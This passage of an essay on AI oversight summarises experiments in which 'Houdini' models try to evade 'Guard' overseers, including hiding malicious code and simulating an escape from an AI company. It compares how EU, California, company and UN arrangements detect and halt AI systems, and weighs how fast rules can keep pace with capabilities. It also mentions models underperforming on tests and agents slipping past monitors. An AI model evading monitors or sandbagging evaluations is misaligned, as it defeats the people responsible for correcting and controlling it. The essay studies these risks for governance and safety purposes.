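People still have to decide what an agent may access or change, which alerts should pause it automatically, and which actions must wait for approval. They also have to investigate the alerts and test the monitor, for example by planting violations and counting how many it finds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that effective control doesn't require a person to approve every action, as long as people can still constrain the system when conditions change.

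### When the system is more capable than its overseer

Automated monitors may also be weaker than the models they watch, because a developer may trust an older, less capable model more than a new one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how much this difference in ability matters. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to evade oversight by a "Guard". In one, Houdini hides a malicious function in a computer program and Guard has to find it. The others are the social deception game Mafia, a debate in front of a judge, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

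They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. A 400-point gap means users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. They then rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini, and estimated how often an overseer would succeed at different gaps in ability.

The overseer's chances of success generally fell as the gap grew. With a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 9.4% in the escape game, 10.0% in the hidden-code game, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in the debate, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

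These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Shorter steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If three independent checks each work 90% of the time, all three work only 73% of the time (0.9³). Engels and colleagues found that extra steps helped in some games and hurt in others, depending on whether the overseer started with an advantage.

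In these experiments, greater ability did not always favour the system trying to escape. In the debate and the escape game, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In the hidden-code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Developers may therefore be able to arrange the work so that oversight is easier, for example by having two models argue opposite sides in front of a third.

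The percentages are not forecasts for real companies, because the games were simple, the models misbehaved on the researchers' instructions, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. A real overseer can also restrict a system's permissions. The direction of the result is more believable than the exact figures, and it suggests that a working monitor needs new tests whenever the developer trains a better model.

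The more often people depend on a check, the more likely it is to fail at least once, even if it is very reliable. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which any single failure would mean losing control permanently. If the check fails 1% of the time, the chance of still having control after *n* rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below half after 69 rounds.

### The arrangements compared

The table sets the rules, laws, pledges and bodies against the main conditions.

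| Arrangement | Who detects problems | Who can object | Who can stop the system | Legal force | Who wrote the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU human oversight rules for high-risk systems | Overseers whom the deployer appoints | The overseers; people whom a decision harms can demand an explanation | The overseers, who can override or halt it | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | EU lawmakers, with standards bodies adding detail |
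| EU rules and code for the most capable models | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | Evaluators, by publishing; the AI Office, by questioning the developer | The developer; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The Act is binding, the code voluntary | EU lawmakers; independent experts drafted the code, with about a thousand participants |
| California's current laws | The developer, its staff and any auditor it hires | Employees, with protection against retaliation | The developer, or a court if the state sues | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | The legislature, after advice from experts and industry |
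| California's proposals | Licensed verifiers | Verifiers, by reporting to the state | The developer, or the state in an emergency | None yet | State agencies, after consulting outside experts |
| Company frameworks and embedded evaluators | Company staff and the evaluators they admit | Evaluators, by publishing within agreed limits | The company | None specific to AI | The company, after negotiating with evaluators |
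| White House accord | Internal teams and an auditor the company chooses | The auditor, to a committee of the board | The company | None | Trump presented it and six companies signed |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Forty experts, using evidence from others | Governments and outside groups, in meetings and submissions | Nobody | None over developers | UN member states |

In every arrangement that covers the most advanced models, the developer is the first to see a problem and normally the only one able to stop it quickly. Outsiders have gained much more access to information than power to intervene. METR's staff at Anthropic can read most of what the company's own risk teams read, but their only power is to publish what they find. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it learns about the model mainly from the developer's reports and answers, and from any tests it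 can run itself. Suppose METR found that Anthropic's monitors missed half of the escape attempts by the company's agents. The terms Reuters reported in October include no duty to tell a regulator, and no regulator would have to act on the finding.

California's proposals would connect the two powers. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would give the state their unredacted findings, and state officials could order a halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate. The legislature would still have to decide what counts as "compelling", but of the arrangements in the table, this one comes closest to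 meeting all the conditions for advanced models. It is also the only one that would have independent experts regularly test a developer's ability to shut its models down.

Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and propose a supervisor inside the laboratory with a contractual right to halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside a sandbox. The supervisor would be paid from a fund that all the laboratories contribute to. A contract could take effect sooner than a law. But they acknowledge that a laboratory could withdraw from the contract if a halt would set it back by years, so they expect lasting oversight to need legislation.

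There is a case for separating the power to evaluate a project from the power to stop it. Engineers may speak more freely to an evaluator who cannot cancel their project, and companies have less reason to pressure someone who can only report. American air safety works roughly this way, with one agency investigating crashes and making recommendations and another able to ground aircraft. It matters more, though, that the evaluator must pass on serious findings and that the authority must respond by a fixed date.

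The arrangements are weaker on the remaining conditions. Their penalties fall mostly on companies, and a $1 million fine is trivial to a developer with billions in revenue, so the people who approve a dangerous test may face few consequences. Reversal gets even less attention. The Commission's power to recall a model would do little about an open-weight model already in circulation. None of the arrangements requires organisations to show that they could manage without an AI system, so passive loss of control could continue even if every overseer followed the rules.

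### Did wider participation help?

The EU's code offers mixed evidence that participation by many groups makes control more effective. The code gives outside evaluators rights that the Act does not mention, but performance indicators were removed during drafting, and outsiders cannot tell who was responsible for the addition or the removal. The Commission's power to recall a model comes from the Act, which lawmakers passed, not from the code.

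In California, companies' participation seems to have weakened the rules. Governor Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill that required a shutdown capability, siding with technology companies that called it too rigid. The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025) reports that, according to supporters, the law he signed a year later drew on advice from his expert group and feedback from industry. That law has no shutdown requirement. The state's 2026 report, in which AI developers had no formal role, revived the idea.

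The evaluators' negotiations are a more encouraging case. According to The Indian Express, both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published on 5 October, though Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all of its discussions. On 14 October METR publicly called for private interviews with staff and timely publication. The next day Anthropic announced terms under which it could not veto METR's findings. The sequence doesn't prove that METR's pressure caused the change, but METR had leverage that most participants in a consultation lack, because Anthropic wanted METR's name on the arrangement and METR could have refused.

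At the United Nations, outside groups emphasized safety more than governments did, but the Dialogue has no power over developers, so it didn't change anyone's control over an AI system. The White House accord had the narrowest group of signatories and gives outsiders no power to stop anything. This fits the view that participation helps, but the accord could be weak simply because it is voluntary.

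There are too few cases, with legal powers too different, to isolate the effect of participation. The comparison gives some support to the claim that outsiders help make evidence accessible, but almost none to the claim that they help create a power to stop, which in these cases has come from legislators and officials. Drafters could make the effect of participation easier to assess in future by publishing who asked for each change and why they accepted it.

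## Whether rule-making can keep pace with AI capabilities

The arrangements compared above took from weeks to years to set up, and AI systems kept improving in the meantime. Rules lagged behind new technology long before AI, and a monitoring rule that suits one generation of models may do little to control the next.

### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In his example, a government in 1908 could easily have influenced how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen the air pollution they would cause.

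The EU's AI Act shows how hard it is to regulate early. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no special rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add such rules while they were still negotiating the rest. Regulating late is also hard. In the example of the benefits agency whose caseworkers have retired, the minister knows what is wrong with the system, but millions of people depend on it.

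Societies have controlled technology better since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article covering several decades, finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technologies fairly well. Rules on car exhaust came late but largely caught up. The risks of nuclear power were hard to calculate, but reactors were few, competent organisations ran them, and almost everyone wanted strict safety. In the 1970s, scientists paused some experiments that combined genes from different organisms until they had assessed the risks and tightened laboratory procedures.

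Advanced AI has only some of these advantages. Like nuclear power, it depends on a few organisations and large facilities. But there is much less agreement on strict safety, and governments cannot pause the work by withholding research grants. Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The car example is also of limited use here, because the article counts late control as a success only if the damage is not sudden or irreversible, and nobody could recover from a strict loss of control.

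The pacing problem is the gap between a technology and its rules when the technology changes faster. It can exist without Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators may know exactly which rule they want and still need three years to pass it. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* quotes Yoshua Bengio's view that AI is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". *The Moral Check* (2026) describes the same problem as exponential progress in AI against linear progress in oversight. That contrast is rather loose, because nobody measures oversight on the same scale as AI capabilities, and a model that can do tasks twice as long does not require twice as many rules.

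Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel both describe an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may happen first. Collingridge assumed that waiting at least brings knowledge, but with AI, that knowledge may be about systems that developers have already replaced. The 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues, for example, covered models only up to the middle of 2025.

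Tests of AI capabilities also go out of date. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On a test of advanced scientific reasoning, the best models now answer about 95% of questions correctly, so the test hardly distinguishes very capable models from even better ones.

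The panel still considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Researchers can build harder tests, look for dangerous behaviour inside models and monitor them after release. The panel also publishes briefs between its yearly reports, and its brief on the Hugging Face attack came out 26 days after OpenAI's technical report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests broadening what counts as evidence to include simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies. Legislators who accept such evidence can act before a disaster, though they will sometimes act on a simulation that turns out to be wrong.

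### How large is the gap?

The time horizon is a rough measure of AI capabilities. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The UN panel cites a study in which the time horizon doubled every four to seven months for certain software tasks. If a rule takes *m* months to come into effect and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in that time.

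Work on the EU's code of practice began at the end of September 2024, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about 22 months later. In California, Governor Newsom signed the law on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, and auditors must register from 1 January 2029, almost 28 months later. He has since brought some deadlines forward by about a year, and the last row shows the effect the same change would have on the registration deadline.

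| Period | Months | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: start of drafting to enforcement powers | 22 | 5.5 doublings, or 45 times | 3.1 doublings, or 9 times |
| California: signature to registration of auditors | 28 | 7 doublings, or 128 times | 4 doublings, or 16 times |
| The same California deadline, a year earlier | 16 | 4 doublings, or 16 times | 2.3 doublings, or 5 times |

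Suppose an agent could do a one-hour task when work on the EU code began. By the time the Commission could fine anyone, its successors could do a 45-hour task, more than a working week, at the faster rate, or a nine-hour task at the slower rate. Uncertainty about how fast AI is improving matters as much as the timetable. If California's deadline were a year earlier, task length would still grow 16-fold before it at the faster rate, as much as it would by the original deadline at the slower rate.

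The EU figure somewhat overstates the delay, because developers' duties took effect in August 2025, ten months after drafting began, although nobody could enforce them yet.

Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to an agent's time horizon. An agent that can complete every step of a break-in except the last does its target little harm. A small improvement could make it dangerous, while a further doubling of its time horizon might add very little danger. The measure also doesn't capture whether an agent would try to evade its overseers or whether it has internet access.

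METR, which publishes the best-known series of AI time-horizon measurements, warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had already put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The series therefore cannot reliably show whether the time horizon kept doubling through the rest of 2026.

### Why the gap could widen

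The table uses a constant doubling time. Pessimists expect it to shrink, because AI systems have begun to do AI research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

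Even a modest feedback effect would matter. If the horizon first doubled in four months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would double about 7.6 times in 22 months and grow about 190-fold, instead of 45-fold. The same assumption gives infinitely many doublings within 40 months, which is impossible, so a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments would eventually have to slow the growth. But that might happen only after the systems had become too capable for people to control.

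The companies' figures are weaker evidence than they first appear. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and people supervised all of it. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These findings suggest that AI is already speeding up parts of research, but people still have to judge which results are good.

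According to Bengio and colleagues, developers also know things that officials do not, including the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they have released. If a company uses a model for six months before releasing it, a regulator who tests only released models is 1.5 doublings behind at the faster rate, so the company's newest system could handle tasks nearly three times as long as anything the regulator has seen.

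The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff they need, so officials may not be able to use better information if they get it. A regulator with two qualified engineers might take six months to review one developer's safety report, and by then the developer may have moved on to another model.

### Why it may matter less than it seems

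Organisations outside the AI laboratories are often slow to adopt AI. The panel lists high upfront costs, uncertain returns, difficulty finding good uses and resistance to change as obstacles. A hospital might take three years to let an agent assign beds, even if a suitable model already existed. This slowness is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for regarding AI as a normal technology. It is also a good reply to concerns about passive loss of control, because people can hand decisions to AI systems only as fast as they adopt those systems.

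The reply that adoption is slow is much weaker for active loss of control, which doesn't require any customers, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Adoption can also be quick when it takes little effort. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to the panel, though using a chatbot is very different from letting an agent run a hospital ward.

Some rules also stay useful longer than others. Bengio and colleagues explain that thresholds based on the computing power used in training may become less effective, because developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers. By contrast, a rule that a developer must be able to stop all its agents within an hour would make just as much sense for a model ten times as capable. Rules about outcomes and procedures therefore need fewer amendments, but someone still has to decide how to test whether the developer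 can stop its agents, and next year's models may be able to evade a test that works this year.

Regulators also have few organisations to watch. At several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips, a single company has at least 80% of the world market, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC manufactures the leading chips and Nvidia designs them. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and that the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027 if this continues. Only a handful of companies could pay that much, so an inspector could keep track of them. However, older abilities become cheaper and spread through open-weight models, so regulators have this advantage only while an ability is new.

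There is also little sign so far of a sustained speed-up in 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with an average of about 14 since September 2024. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, although he can see unreleased models that Epoch cannot test, and research that AI did in August would take some months to show up in a released model. Even without a speed-up, AI capabilities are already advancing fast for a legislature to keep up with.

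### Ways to keep up, and what they cost

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes that rules should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its current rate or speeds up, because institutions cannot rely on any single forecast. This is a useful standard for choosing among the remedies.

Legislators can pass a general duty and delegate the details to a body that works faster than they do. Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice in about nine months. But delegation does not always save time. The EU also delegated the standards for high-risk systems, and these were so late that lawmakers postponed the duties that depended on them. Delegation also leaves difficult choices, such as how much risk the public should bear, to people voters cannot remove.

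A review clause makes lawmakers return to a rule by a fixed date. With a review every two years, the time horizon would grow 64-fold between reviews at the faster rate and 11-fold at the slower one. Yearly reviews would cut this to eightfold and about threefold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends letting officials change what a threshold measures as well as its number. The AI Act already lets the Commission adjust the Act's computing threshold without a new law.

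Reviews also give a rule's opponents another chance to weaken it. The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus about eight months after the Commission proposed it, which shows that legislatures can change AI law quickly when they want to, but its main effect on high-risk systems was to postpone the rules.

Rules triggered by measured capabilities come closest to keeping pace with AI. For example, a law could require round-the-clock human monitoring once a developer's agents can complete 40-hour tasks half the time. The duty would take effect sooner if progress sped up, without a new vote, and would never apply if progress stalled before that point.

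The weakness is that nobody could reliably tell, with METR's current tasks, whether an agent had reached the 40-hour threshold. Models can also underperform on tests, as they did in experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite. A legislature could apply the duty whenever a developer cannot show that its model is below the threshold. Anthropic did something like this voluntarily when it released Claude Opus 4. Such a rule would impose some safeguards that prove unnecessary, but it would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests.

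Emergency powers, such as the shutdown power in California's November report, let officials act before the ordinary rules are updated. They are most useful against a fast attack with an obvious source, but cannot fix a slow dependence on AI like the benefits agency's. They also only delay the need for a permanent rule. If officials halt a model for 14 days and nobody can agree on a permanent rule by then, they must either let the model run again or keep extending a power that lawmakers meant to be temporary. Each extension makes that power more like a licensing system that no legislature approved.

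More technical staff would make all of these remedies work better. Hiring 100 engineers at an average of $300,000 a year would cost a government $30 million annually, about 3% of the price of a billion-dollar training run. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends that public bodies monitor how long AI systems can work unaided, which tools they can use and how reliable they are in each field. The aim is to notice when a new kind of harm or dependence becomes plausible.

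People with these skills are scarce, so a government may hire away an outside evaluator's best staff, which would be a bigger drawback than paying their salaries.

The remaining option is to slow the technology, as several company leaders proposed in September. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, the horizon would grow about 7-fold during the 22 months of the EU's process instead of 45-fold. No realistic change to the Commission's timetable would achieve as much, because with a four-month doubling time, officials would have to cut the process to 11 months to get the same result.

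Slowing down could also delay large benefits. The UN panel describes an AI screening programme in India that has examined over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands from preventable blindness. A slowdown limited to frontier models would leave such programmes running but might delay better ones. It would also require a way to verify compliance. The 1970s pause in genetic research was easier to maintain because the researchers were a small community that relied heavily on public money. A slower pace helps only if somebody uses the extra time to write rules or solve technical problems.

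### Does wide participation take too long?

Wide consultation can slow rule-making. The AI Act required the code of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late. Wide participation may have contributed to the delay, since the chairs had to collect and answer comments on three drafts.

The delay did not postpone enforcement, though, because the Act had already fixed the dates on which developers' duties and the Commission's powers would begin. Drafting took about nine of the 22 months, and the legal timetable accounted for the other 13. Even if officials had written the code alone in four months, the Commission could not have fined anyone before August 2026. The main drawback of the late publication was that companies had only about three weeks to study the final text before their duties began.

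Narrower processes have moved faster but have not produced binding rules any sooner. California's November proposals still need a vote in the legislature, and the White House accord has no legal force.

Participation slows rule-making more when every participant can block the result. Bengio and colleagues note that international coordination can involve long negotiations among countries with different priorities and leaves less room for regulatory experiments. Two countries that try different reporting rules may learn within a year which works better, whereas a treaty might commit both to the same flawed rule.

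Supporters of participation argue that it is worth the time because companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. The evidence for this is thin. Meta signed the less demanding White House accord but refused to sign the EU code, even though developers had their own workshops with the code's chairs. This suggests that the requirements of a text matter more to a company than the chance to comment on it.

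Signing also does not guarantee compliance. Over the next few years, the AI Office could compare signatories with other developers, for example by counting late incident reports. Any difference might not result from signing, however, because the companies that signed may have been more careful to begin with.

Participation might also save time by revealing mistakes before a rule or system spreads. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a project in which teachers, students, researchers, technology companies and policymakers test AI for education before schools adopt it widely. A teacher may notice within a week that pupils accept an AI tutor's wrong answers, which an official might otherwise learn from exam results two years later. Testing a system also gives participants evidence to contribute, rather than only the opinions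 they might offer on a draft rule.

### Are hasty rules worse than late ones?

Some people prefer late rules to hasty ones because early mistakes can last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the history of the internet to argue that early choices can shape a technology's development for a long time. It concludes that governments should take early choices seriously, but the same history can also support waiting until they know more.

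A hasty rule may also regulate harmless AI systems and miss dangerous ones, because AI is hard to define. *Social Control of Technological Risks* includes it in a group of technologies with this problem, since one name covers many different activities. If legislators define AI too rigidly, developers can escape the rule with small technical changes, as researchers did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

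Too much caution can also cause deaths. The article compares the roughly 4,000 cancer deaths scientists project from the Chernobyl accident with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. If strict safety rules led utilities to burn coal instead of building reactors, those rules may have caused deaths. A rule that kept a good diagnostic system out of hospitals for two years could do similar harm to patients nobody could identify.

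People have used the speed of innovation as an excuse for having no rules. Torreggiani and colleagues recall that industrialists in the age of steam argued that rapid innovation made rules obsolete. Deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s. Boilers did keep changing, but even an outdated inspection rule might have prevented some of those deaths.

Whether to make a rule quickly or wait depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a hasty rule costs the economy $5 billion a year and takes four years to repeal, for a total of $20 billion, while waiting adds a 0.01% chance of human extinction that the rule would have prevented. With Stix and colleagues' figure of $550 trillion for the cost of extinction, the expected cost of waiting is $55 billion, so the hasty rule is better. If the added chance is 0.001%, the expected cost of waiting falls to $5.5 billion,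 and it is better to wait. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart, and a badly written rule might not prevent the catastrophe.

Deciding whether to regulate before the evidence is clear is easier when a mistaken rule would cost little. Suppose the law required each large developer to practise shutting down its agents four times a year, at a cost of $1 million each time. If the exercise proved pointless, ten developers would have wasted $40 million a year, but officials would have learned how long a shutdown takes, and the legislature could end the requirement with little disruption. A cap on the size of training runs could cost far more, and it would be harder to tell whether it had prevented anything, so the case for waiting for better evidence is much stronger.
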